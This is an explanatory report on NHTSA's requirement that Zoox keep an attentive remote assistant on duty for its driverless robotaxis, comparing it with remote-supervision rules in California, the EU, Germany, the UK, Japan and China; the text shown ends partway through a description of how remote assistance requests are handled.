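# The requirement that a remote assistant stay attentive while autonomous vehicles operate

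## What does the requirement say?

On August 4, 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent the robotaxi company Zoox a letter permitting it, under 28 conditions, to run cars without a steering wheel or pedals on public roads. The seventh condition in NHTSA (2025) allows the vehicles to operate only while Zoox has a trained remote assistant on duty who "at all times, is attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle ...". The assistant must also be prepared to keep a vehicle stopped or make it pull over, "should the need arise".

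NHTSA stated this duty, the attentiveness condition, in one sentence and did not define the sentence's central word. How much the condition requires depends partly on the other conditions in the letter and partly on an application from Zoox that the public cannot read in full.

### The car and the people who support it

Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its car from the outset to carry passengers without a driver. The car has two rows of inward-facing seats and can travel in either direction. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, which advises companies that seek exemptions, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis, even if only within set conditions. Those conditions might be certain streets, a top speed or dry weather.

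An ADS will eventually meet a situation it wasn't designed to handle. It should then bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle can also request help from a person elsewhere, according to *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), a guide from SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions NHTSA adopted in the letter. This help, called remote assistance, can be information, advice or a simple command, such as approval to drive around a parked truck. The ADS still steers and brakes, whereas in remote driving the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

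Neither definition settles whether anyone watches a vehicle that has not requested help. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow vehicles on fixed routes, lists remote monitoring separately from remote assistance and remote driving. Under continuous watching, a remote person follows the vehicles all the time to notice trouble unprompted, whereas under on-request assistance, the person acts only when the vehicle, a rider or a colleague asks. Someone who waits for requests can do little about a danger that the vehicle fails to detect. For example, Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

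### Why a car without pedals needs permission

Manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Regulators designed those standards mainly around human-driven vehicles (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For example, Standard No. 135 requires a brake pedal, which Zoox left out because it never intends a human to drive the car, according to NHTSA's notice about a later application from the company (*Zoox*, 2026). Federal law generally prohibits a company from making for sale, selling, or putting into interstate commerce a vehicle that doesn't meet every applicable standard, unless NHTSA grants an exemption.

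In July 2022, Zoox announced that its car complied with every applicable standard, instead of asking for an exemption. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation that followed, calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for doing so. The agency's staff inspected two of the cars and sent Zoox a report in December 2024 that listed multiple apparent violations. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), dated June 5, still maintained that the company had certified the cars in good faith, but applied for an exemption to settle the matter. NHTSA granted the request two months later and closed the investigation the same day.

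NHTSA granted the exemption under section 30114(a) of the vehicle safety statute, which covers special purposes such as research and demonstrations. The agency had previously used that section only for imported vehicles. The terms suit a demonstration because Zoox may not keep fares and may run its cars only on listed roads in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas.

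This legal route explains how a vehicle regulator came to set rules for remote assistants. The federal standards govern equipment, and NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), a decision on a driverless delivery vehicle, acknowledges that they contain nothing about how well an ADS drives. It adds that a manufacturer may put an ADS on any vehicle that otherwise complies and has no unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that installs an ADS in a conventional car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no exemption, so NHTSA has no exemption letter in which to require an attentive assistant. A driverless car that kept these controls would not be subject to the duty, even though remote help is useful because the car has no driver.

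### The condition, phrase by phrase

The letter gives the most guidance on the word "trained." Condition 17 requires assistants to receive specific training on passenger safety and emergency response, but NHTSA does not specify a number of hours, an examination or a qualification. The industry has since begun to write its own guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, but SAE issued it on August 25, 2026, three weeks after the Zoox letter expired. It is binding only if a regulator or a contract adopts it.

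"On duty" means that a person must be at work, and Condition 5 requires that person to be a Zoox employee. The cars must not operate when nobody is on duty. An inspector could check this from a staffing log. NHTSA left the rest of the working arrangement to the company, including shift lengths, break times and handovers between assistants. The published conditions also don't require the assistant to be in any particular country.

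"At all times" applies to both being attentive and being prepared, with no exception for brief lapses. Read literally, the condition puts Zoox in breach if an assistant glances at a phone for a few seconds while every car is running normally. NHTSA was more lenient about lost connections. Condition 20 requires Zoox to report each time a vehicle loses its connection to the fleet operations center for longer than 15 seconds, so the agency evidently expected interruptions and wanted a record of the long ones. During such an interruption, the assistant may be alert but unable to stop the car. It is unclear from the letter whether this also violates the attentiveness condition.

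The hardest word to interpret is "attentive". It ordinarily means that people have their minds on the task, which requires more than sitting at the desk or facing the screen. But NHTSA did not say what the assistant must pay attention to. It could be live video from each car, a map of the fleet, or a queue of incoming requests.

Some evidence supports the demanding reading. NHTSA writes in its summary of the application that the assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", will "monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". It also mentions a "remote supervision center". The condition itself requires a person who is attentive as well as prepared, and "prepared" would have been nearly enough if the agency had wanted only someone who answers promptly when a car requests help.

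There is also support for the lighter reading, in which assistants wait alertly for requests. In the same summary, NHTSA describes the assistants as available to provide assistance, and the job title it chose describes a helper. The phrase "should the need arise" does not specify whether the assistant must notice the need or the vehicle must detect it and raise an alarm. On balance, the wording favors some form of watching. Still, a company could follow the lighter reading without contradicting any published phrase of the condition. This is a serious gap because the two readings describe different jobs.

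"Prepared to initiate" concerns readiness, the ability to choose and carry out the right action in the time available. "Initiate" is a careful choice of verb because the assistant gives the order and the ADS does the braking, which keeps the task within remote assistance. The published conditions don't specify how quickly the assistant must respond. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed limit in the letter, a car covers 66 feet every second. If an assistant needs ten seconds to notice a problem, find the right vehicle and press the right control, the car travels 660 feet in that time.

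NHTSA probably did not expect the assistant to prevent sudden collisions. If a child runs into the road, only the ADS can react soon enough. A remote order to stop is more useful when trouble builds over many seconds or minutes, such as when a car heads toward a flooded street or is about to set off while a rider is in distress. The actions NHTSA chose fit that interpretation, since "remain stopped" matters only for a car that has already stopped and might move again, and "pull over" requires time and space.

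All three actions favor stopping, which has its own risks. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. NHTSA recognizes this elsewhere in the letter by requiring Zoox to report cars that become stuck. So the assistant has to notice that something is wrong and also judge whether stopping would help. The condition does not require the assistant to be ready to get a stranded car moving again.

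The requirement pairs one assistant with "each Vehicle", and NHTSA set no ratio of assistants to vehicles. With 50 cars on the road, the initial limit, a single assistant would be enough if that person was prepared to stop every one of them. Being ready for the fleet in general would not meet the requirement. If an assistant spent four minutes talking to an anxious rider and could not also stop the other 49 cars during the call, Zoox would need a second person. The condition therefore limits the ratio indirectly, through the number of cars one person can be ready to stop, which NHTSA did not say how to measure.

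The published conditions contain no test of attentiveness, no staffing ratio and no response time. A federal safety standard would need more detail. NHTSA explains in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that it must state a standard in objective terms, with objective test procedures that a manufacturer can use to confirm compliance. The word "attentive" alone would not meet that requirement. For an exemption, however, the statute lets NHTSA choose terms that it considers appropriate, so the agency could require attentiveness without first working out how to test for it. This left Zoox to decide, at least initially, what counts as compliance.

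### The conditions that work with it

Other conditions fill in part of what Condition 7 leaves out. Conditions 5 and 6 allow remote assistance throughout, as long as it matches the letter and the application. NHTSA permits remote driving only for recovering a vehicle, repositioning it or similar short operations in the field, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". So an assistant who sees a car heading for trouble is not supposed to take over the steering. Under Condition 11, either the ADS or the remote assistant must be able to sound a horn that people can hear from 200 feet away.

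Condition 10 covers what happens after a vehicle stops. Zoox must have field staff it can send to any vehicle whenever the vehicles are operating, and those staff must have a means of taking control of the vehicle and moving it to a safe place. This makes the remote assistant's duty more reasonable, because an assistant who orders a stop knows that a colleague can go and clear the road. However, NHTSA does not set a time limit for the colleague to arrive.

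Condition 9 limited the consequences of an early mistake by capping Zoox at 50 vehicles operating at once. The cap applied until Zoox had reported on a full month of operation, supplied certain performance figures for August and met NHTSA to discuss the results. Zoox then had to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback. The published criteria for lifting the cap did not cover staffing. For example, Zoox did not have to show that its assistants could stop 50 vehicles before it operated more.

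Condition 17 comes closest to a check on the people themselves. Besides the training, it requires Zoox to monitor its remote assistants and field staff regularly and to review their performance at least as often as the application describes. But NHTSA withheld all of the application's attachments at Zoox's request when it released the company's letter, so an outsider cannot tell how often Zoox promised to review an assistant's work, or whether the review concerns attention at all. A manager who listens to a sample of recorded calls is monitoring performance but will learn very little about whether assistants stay attentive between calls.

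The same application may fill other gaps. Condition 14 forbids Zoox to depart from the operations it described there unless NHTSA first agrees. If Zoox told the agency that one assistant would oversee a certain number of cars, it must keep to that number even though the public conditions don't include it. The published letter also has blank spaces that look like redactions, under a heading about claimed confidential business information. The blanks cover part of the passage describing the remote assistants, part of Condition 6, all of Condition 8, the name of the performance figures in Condition 9 and the software version in Condition 15. Condition 8, which directly follows the attentiveness condition, might contain a ratio or a time limit, or it might deal with something else.

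NHTSA relied on reports to find out how the arrangement worked. Under Condition 18, Zoox must notify the agency of any situation in which a vehicle put someone's safety at risk. The listed examples include a car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without outside help for more than two minutes, and a car that somebody has to recover from a lane. Zoox has one business day to report crashes and injuries and five for everything else. Condition 20 adds a monthly report of less dramatic events, among them:

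- system failures and unplanned disengagements of the ADS;
- unplanned help from a person, such as a remote assistant's confirmation or guidance;
- attempts to reach a minimal risk condition;
- lost connections longer than 15 seconds;
- very hard braking or acceleration.

For each event, Zoox must describe what started it, what part remote assistance played, and when that assistance began and, if applicable, ended. NHTSA could learn from a year of these reports how often and where the cars needed help, but it would learn less about whether the assistants were attentive. An assistant's failure to notice a developing problem can appear in the monthly report only if the problem becomes a reportable event. Even then, Zoox need not record how many cars the assistant was covering or how long the assistant took to respond. The video that Zoox must keep for at least four months shows the view ahead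 of and behind the car, not the assistant. Condition 28 allows NHTSA to inspect the vehicles on request but gives it no matching right to inspect the room where the assistants work.

NHTSA reserved the right to modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's permission at its discretion, whether because of a safety concern or because Zoox had violated a term. Leaving the remote assistant's chair empty would be an obvious violation. If an assistant was in the chair but had stopped paying attention, NHTSA would need evidence of this, which its conditions do not require Zoox to collect.

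### From the letter to the commercial exemption

The permission ran for one year, to August 4, 2026. On August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after the letter, Zoox applied for an exemption that would also let it charge fares. NHTSA granted the exemption on July 30, 2026. It runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers parts of eight safety standards (NHTSA, 2026). According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, it is the first exemption of its kind for an automated passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls.

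Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, compared with the 50 it could run at first under the letter. A duty to be prepared to stop "each Vehicle" would mean much more work in a fleet of that size, whether it fell to one assistant or many.

The new exemption also has a different legal basis, section 30113, which requires NHTSA to publish the application, invite comments and explain its decision. A permanent term in the published decision makes the vehicles subject to continuing oversight, and an instrument called an Operational Authorization sets out the detailed operating rules. NHTSA argues that fixed terms suit an ADS badly because its abilities can change a great deal over a vehicle's life. The agency can widen the area of operation or tighten a rule by issuing a new authorization, without rewriting the exemption. Under its interim guidance, NHTSA discusses the conditions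 with the applicant beforehand and aims to put safety first without unduly burdening the company.

It is not established whether NHTSA kept the attentiveness condition, reworded it or dropped it. To find out, one would need the full text of the grant, at volume 91, page 48494 of the *Federal Register*, and the first Operational Authorization, which under the agency's own procedure belongs in the public docket. The abstract of the grant mentions the oversight structure but not remote staff. The Reuters report in Carrier Management gives some of the terms: all remote operators must be in the United States, and Zoox must publish maps of where its cars run and make additional reports on matters such as crashes and inappropriate stops. The location rule was not among the published conditions of 2025. It shows that NHTSA still regulates the remote workforce in some respect, but it does not require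 operators to be attentive.

Since the authorization can change, the requirement could also change during the two years. An attentiveness duty in the published decision would bind the exempted cars for as long as they exist, while one in an authorization would last until NHTSA issued a different authorization.

### What NHTSA asked of Nuro

The agency did not always use the 2025 wording. In February 2020 it exempted Nuro's R2X, a small electric delivery vehicle that was the first automated vehicle to receive a general exemption under section 30113. The R2X carried goods but no people, and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. A remote operator could take over the driving, which the agency understood to be a "fallback".

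NHTSA's terms required Nuro to be able to issue a "stop order" that would make every deployed vehicle safely stop operating as quickly as possible if either the company or the agency found an unreasonable risk. The terms did not address the remote operator's state of mind. Nuro could comply with a working command and somebody authorized to send it, whereas Zoox needed a person whose attention never lapsed and who could act on a single car.

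NHTSA did, however, require Nuro to report in more detail on the human role. Every 90 days, the company had to describe each remote takeover and any accompanying technical problem, such as signal delay. NHTSA's definition of a takeover included cases in which the operator stepped in without a prompt from the ADS. If a remote operator was in control during a crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it, Nuro had to supply a timeline of the operator's relevant actions and describe any technical fault, such as a poor field of view, that could have contributed. A similar requirement would have been useful in the Zoox letter, because an unprompted takeover is direct evidence that somebody was watching. Zoox's monthly report has no separate entry for the equivalent act, an assistant's unprompted order to stop.

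The differences between the vehicles may explain part of the change. A slow cargo carrier has no passenger who might need rescue, and it does less damage when it hits something. NHTSA does not explain the phrase "attentive and prepared" in the letter, so this is a guess.

### Guidance in preparation

NHTSA has begun to ask future applicants the questions that the Zoox letter left open. In its interim guidance, it suggests that a company describe how it trains and assesses its remote assistants, how it will oversee them, which controls and displays they have, and the ratio of assistants on duty to vehicles in operation. A company may omit the ratio, and NHTSA does not say what figure it would consider too high. The guidance is still open to revision, and NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days after a trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requested more time.

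A separate NHTSA project addresses the subject more directly. *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a press release about the Zoox exemption and other measures, announced the first update since 2017 of the agency's technical guidance for developers of automated vehicles. Key topics include remote assistance, emergency responders, safety management and behavior after a crash. According to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the notice that opened the docket, NHTSA will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for a year or longer and then combine the chapters into a final document. Neither the press release nor the abstract of the notice states what NHTSA will recommend on attentiveness, staffing or response times.

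Guidance may soon matter more than exemption terms, because the legal basis for those terms is weakening. NHTSA has proposed amending several standards so that they no longer require equipment for human drivers in vehicles that have none, and it expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once this work is complete. Tesla has already deployed the Cybercab, which also lacks human controls, in Austin without an exemption. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating the deployment. Once a car without pedals can comply with the ordinary standards, its maker will not need an exemption, and NHTSA will need another legal instrument to require a trained and attentive person on duty.

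## Do other rules make a person watch from a distance?

Most other rules do not make a person watch from a distance. Lawmakers in California, Germany and the European Union (EU) wrote their rules for a remote person who answers when a vehicle signals a problem and who can make it stop. Japan comes closest to requiring continuous watching, though its law directs the person's attention to the monitoring equipment. China's national guidance sets a minimum number of remote staff per vehicle. In the United Kingdom, a car that needs someone to watch it and intervene immediately does not legally count as self-driving.

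### Two theories of what keeps the car safe

These differences reflect two theories, both of which appear in NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, issued seven months before the agency's letter to Zoox. AV STEP proposed a voluntary national program with two levels. Step 1 was for vehicles that rely on "fallback personnel", trained people who continuously supervise a prototype and intervene whenever necessary to prevent a hazard. Step 2 was for vehicles that do not rely on them, so the ADS must respond safely to every driving scenario by itself.

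If the person on duty falls asleep, the vehicle in Step 1 has lost one of its safeguards and should not be on the road. The vehicle in Step 2 is as safe as before, although it may wait a long time behind a parked truck if it needs advice. A regulator who holds the first theory therefore has to care whether the person is alert, while one who holds the second can concentrate on testing the vehicle and treat the remote person mainly as a way to keep traffic moving and passengers informed.

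The attentiveness condition does not fit either level neatly. Zoox's ADS does all the driving and should reach a minimal risk condition unaided, as in Step 2, but somebody must be attentive at all times, as in Step 1. In the AV STEP proposal, NHTSA describes an ADS as performing the driving task "without any expectation of an attentive human driver". The letter doesn't contradict this description, because a remote assistant is not a driver, but it does require an attentive human in another role. NHTSA also acknowledges in the proposal that available testing methods cannot conclusively determine whether an ADS is safe, which is a possible reason to want a second safeguard.

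AV STEP's summary definition of fallback personnel does not require them to be inside the vehicle. They can intervene by "any means of vehicle control", which could include a remote command. But they must be able to prevent a hazardous event, and a remote order to stop will often come too late to do so.

### California: watching ends when the driver gets out

California moves from the first theory to the second as a company advances through the state's permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its regulations on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

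In California, a company first tests its autonomous vehicles with a test driver on board. Under section 227.32(a) of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that driver must have situational awareness of the vehicle and its surroundings or be actively monitoring it, and must be able to take over immediately. After 50,000 miles of this testing (500,000 for heavy trucks), the company may apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. Section 227.42 then lifts the test-driver requirements, and no remote person takes over the driver's duty to watch.

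Section 227.40, which covers remote assistants, treats their work as a series of requests. The company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. It may give assistants only the types of request they have trained and been certified for, and every assistant needs a driver's license. The section does not set a staffing ratio or require anyone to look at a car between requests.

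The DMV is firmer about stopping, and requires that a remote assistant be able to immobilize the vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current travel path, where it can remain stopped. NHTSA's letter includes both actions and a third, pulling over, which the DMV does not require. A company could therefore meet the DMV's requirement with a command that leaves the car in its lane.

California's definition of a remote assistant, in section 227.02(tt), does allow unprompted action. It includes someone who warns the ADS that it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which describes a person who has seen trouble before the car has. California therefore permits an assistant to notice problems first but does not require it. The DMV aligned the definition with SAE International's after autonomous vehicle companies objected that its draft didn't match industry standards, according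 to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The DMV's rules address fatigue for remote drivers but not for remote assistants. Under section 227.38, a company that uses remote drivers must describe its fatigue risk assessments and how it will reduce or prevent the effects of fatigue. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and three years with a valid license. Those who operate heavy trucks must also observe limits on working hours and join a drug and alcohol testing program. The lack of a comparable fatigue rule for assistants is easier to defend if they only answer requests than if companies rely on them to spot danger, because a tired person can still respond to an alarm. Section 228.06 of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants to vehicles that have left the testing program.

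The testing regulations use the phrase "continuously monitor", but software can do the monitoring they describe. To get a driverless testing permit, a company must certify that it has a system and process to continuously monitor the status of the vehicle and its communication link, over a redundant network (section 227.42(f)(1)). A program that reports a flat battery or a weak signal would satisfy much of this requirement without anyone watching the road.

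The strictest time limit applies to calls from emergency services. Since July 1, 2026, an applicant with vehicles under 10,001 pounds has had to certify that remote staff will answer a dedicated line within 30 seconds, and that whoever answers has "situational awareness" of the vehicle. The regulations don't define that phrase. A strict reading would require the person to know what is happening around the car when the phone rings, which would be difficult without continuously watching the whole fleet. Most companies would presumably prefer a looser reading that lets the person call up the car's cameras after answering.

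The DMV also collects information that NHTSA's published conditions did not require Zoox to supply. A company's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe, must describe what triggers remote assistance, how long responses take, what the assistant can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. The DMV sets no maximum for any of these. It could address concerns about understaffing indirectly by limiting the size of a company's fleet, which it may now do when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

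In one respect, the new rules yield less evidence about human watchers than the old ones. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automation, including as a precaution. They now report a takeover only if it responds to a failure that stops the automated driving system from driving reliably. The state therefore no longer counts precautionary takeovers, which showed that somebody was paying attention. California DMV argues that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. That may be right about the vehicles, since a cautious driver could make a good system look bad.

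Zoox tests in San Francisco, so it must follow both federal and California rules. California accepts a federal exemption from the equipment standards if the company supplies a copy and explains how its vehicle deviates from them. While the 2025 letter was in force, NHTSA required the remote assistant to be attentive at all times, but the DMV required only that the assistant be trained, available and able to stop the car.

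### The EU and Germany: the vehicle signals first

The EU sets the technical requirements that a type of vehicle must meet before sale, and each member state decides how those vehicles may operate on its roads.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the technical requirements. Article 2(25) defines a "remote intervention operator" as a person outside the vehicle who may ask the automated driving system (ADS) to begin a minimal risk maneuver, confirm a maneuver that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill, change the route or help passengers. This person must not drive. The definition applies only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so a manufacturer may design a vehicle with no remote operator.

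Annex II makes the vehicle responsible for noticing problems. The ADS must detect the risk of a collision, recognize the limits of the conditions it was designed for, diagnose its own faults, and stop in a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue. If the design includes a remote operator, the vehicle must warn that person when it reaches those limits or suffers a major failure. It must also have cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and outside, but the operator has no duty to watch.

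EU law requires some automated cars to have a driver availability monitoring system, which checks whether the driver is in a position to take over. Under Recital 1 of the regulation, this requirement should not apply to fully automated vehicles. That is logical for a car with no driver, but Annex II does not add an equivalent check on the remote operator.

The most useful provision for checking whether operators pay attention is point 9 of Annex II, which requires the vehicle to record each request from the ADS to the remote operator and each input the operator sends back, timed to within a second. The time between a request and the input that answers it is the operator's response time. An input with no request before it suggests that the operator noticed something unprompted. The published Zoox conditions do not separate responses to requests from unprompted inputs.

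*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, left the definition of the remote operator unchanged. It mainly concerned automated valet parking, for which the EU lifted its limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Robotaxis are still subject to that limit, so the question of how many operators a very large European fleet needs is not yet pressing.

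Germany regulates the person more closely. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires a "technical supervisor" for each one. Section 1d(3) defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve maneuvers for it. The duties in section 1f(2) are to:

- assess a maneuver that the vehicle proposes, and approve it if the data allow a judgment and it is safe;
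- deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary;
- evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed for road safety;
- contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition.

Each duty begins when the vehicle displays or does something. A supervisor who read a novel between signals would not obviously breach any of them, provided the signals got through. If the radio link fails, Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This settles a question that NHTSA's letter left open, which is how an alert person could help when the connection is down.

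Germany relies on the supervisor's expertise rather than vigilance. Section 14 of the 2022 ordinance that implements the act requires a technical supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, training on the vehicle and a driving license. Neither the act nor the ordinance sets the number of vehicles per supervisor. These qualifications suit someone who must judge an unfamiliar maneuver from sensor data, but they would do little to keep someone attentive through eight uneventful hours of video.

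### The United Kingdom: needing a watcher disqualifies the car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the second theory furthest. Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A car that is safe only because someone is watching it and ready to step in therefore fails the test for self-driving.

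If the UK had copied the attentiveness condition, it might have conflicted with this definition. That would depend largely on whether an order to stop counts as intervention "in the driving". A company could reply that the ADS still does the braking, and that its assistant is watching for problems such as distressed passengers and flooded roads, which develop too slowly to need an immediate response. The argument that they conflict would be stronger if the company's safety case depended on an assistant stopping the car within seconds.

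Section 12 of the act provides for licensed operators, which are organizations that take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys with no responsible person on board. The company bears this duty and could meet it with software, staff or both. The act sets no staffing ratio and leaves ministers to settle the detailed requirements in regulations. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

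This approach makes enforcement easier because, if an operator misses a problem, the regulator can hold the company responsible without proving what one employee was thinking about at the time. But the regulator may learn little in advance about whether the company's staff could cope when things go wrong.

### Japan: a duty to monitor the monitor

A 2022 amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act, in effect since April 2023, permits "specified automated operation", which means operating a vehicle without a driver under a permit from the local public safety commission. The vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself when its operating conditions are no longer met. Even so, article 75-20 requires the permit holder to put a designated supervisor either in the vehicle or at a remote post, with equipment that provides images and sound of the road, the traffic and the vehicle.

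Article 75-21 then requires the remote supervisor to monitor whether that equipment is working for as long as the vehicle operates. If it is not working, the supervisor must immediately take steps to end the operation. Unlike the German duties, this one applies even when the vehicle has not sent a request.

The duty in article 75-21 is odd, however, because it concerns the equipment and not the traffic. A supervisor who confirms that every camera feed is live, but misses the cyclist in one of them, has arguably done what the article requires. The lawmakers made sure that a person could look at the road at any moment, but did not require that person to look all the time. That is a sensible compromise if the vehicle can be trusted to stop by itself. A supervisor is also more likely to notice a broken feed than a traffic scene that looks slightly wrong, because the broken feed is a clearer signal.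 The article contains no test of alertness and no limit on the number of vehicles.

### China: counting the staff

Trial guidance on the safety of automated transport services, issued by China's Ministry of Transport in November 2023, lets fully automated taxis use remote safety officers instead of staff on board if the city government agrees and the taxis stay within designated areas. There must be at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, which is easier to inspect than attentiveness. Highly automated taxis, one level lower in China's classification, should still carry a driver or safety officer.

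An inspector can check a ratio by counting people and cars, and the ratio also limits cost-cutting. But it measures attention only indirectly. An officer watching three cars may have nothing to do in light traffic and too much to do if all three need help at once. Determining whether one person can handle three vehicles, or thirty, requires separate evidence about workload.

The national guidance is advisory, and cities control access to their own streets. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, allows fully automated cars to travel without a driver only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. The city can therefore also limit risk by choosing where these cars drive.

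### The UN regulation is not yet in force

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote took place on June 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The main regulation, provisionally numbered 185, can take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives members of the relevant 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation then becomes law for them unless more than a fifth object. The United States belongs instead to a parallel agreement from 1998, whose members may choose to adopt a companion text into their own law.

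The UN rules follow the second theory. They require the manufacturer to show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the January 2026 draft set the standard at the level of a competent and careful human driver.

Other rules contain little about remote staff. The regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a working paper on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The paper proposes that a second version of the regulation distinguish remote monitoring from remote assistance and remote intervention. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version did not address. A country that adopts the regulation will therefore have to decide for itself whether anyone must watch remotely.

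### The rules side by side

| Rule | Must the person notice trouble unprompted? | Must the person be able to stop the vehicle? | Is alertness mentioned or checked? | Fixed staffing ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, remote assistants (§ 227.40) | No | Yes | No | No |
| California, remote drivers (§ 227.38) | No separate duty | Yes | Company must describe how it manages fatigue | No |
| EU, remote intervention operator (Art. 2(25)) | No | May request a stop, if the design includes an operator | No | No |
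| Germany, technical supervisor (§ 1f) | No, the vehicle signals first | Yes | Not among the duties | No |
| UK, licensed operator (s. 12) | The company must detect problems | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Not in the act |
| Japan, remote supervisor (Art. 75-21) | Only a failure of the monitoring equipment | Must end the operation if the equipment fails | Duty to monitor, with no test of alertness | No |
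| China, remote safety officer (2023 guidance) | Not specified in the staffing rule | Expected to handle emergencies | Not specified in the staffing rule | At least one per three vehicles |

Most of these lawmakers agree that the remote person must be able to stop the vehicle, which an inspector can test in a minute by asking someone to press the button. They differ on what that person must notice, and none of the provisions in the table sets a test of whether the person is alert. NHTSA went further than any of them, at least on paper, by requiring attentiveness "at all times".

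### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU has a general law on human oversight of automated systems. Article 14 of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Of the provisions discussed here, this requirement comes closest to recognizing that a person can be present, trained and equipped and still miss an error.

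Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to road vehicles. Under article 2(2), AI systems in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, are exempt from most of the act. But article 109 requires the Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including article 14, into account when it writes technical rules under article 11 of the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. The rules on the remote intervention operator are also based on article 11 of that regulation, so the Commission could use it to require that remote operators' equipment guard against over-reliance on the ADS. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act.

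## Do remote assistants watch the vehicles in practice?

Remote assistants mostly do not watch the vehicles. Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States generally have their assistants wait until a vehicle requests help. Waymo, which has more than 3,000 robotaxis, says its assistants do not monitor them. Zoox is harder to classify because it has described the job in two ways.

The best evidence comes from a Senate inquiry. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, which automates trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by March 26. Markey's office published the replies in a single file, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies stood to benefit if their vehicles looked independent of people, so they may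 have understated what their assistants do, but they had less reason to distort routine facts such as shifts and breaks.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi's lane is blocked in a pickup area, and the ADS detects that the situation is unusual. A Motional vehicle would come to a safe stop, then send a remote assistant some context and a proposed plan. A Waymo car may request advice while still driving, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently without any.

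Waymo's software assigns the request to an available assistant who has passed a certification test for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant examines the scene, then answers the question, approves the plan or proposes another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blockage. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests itself before the answer arrives.

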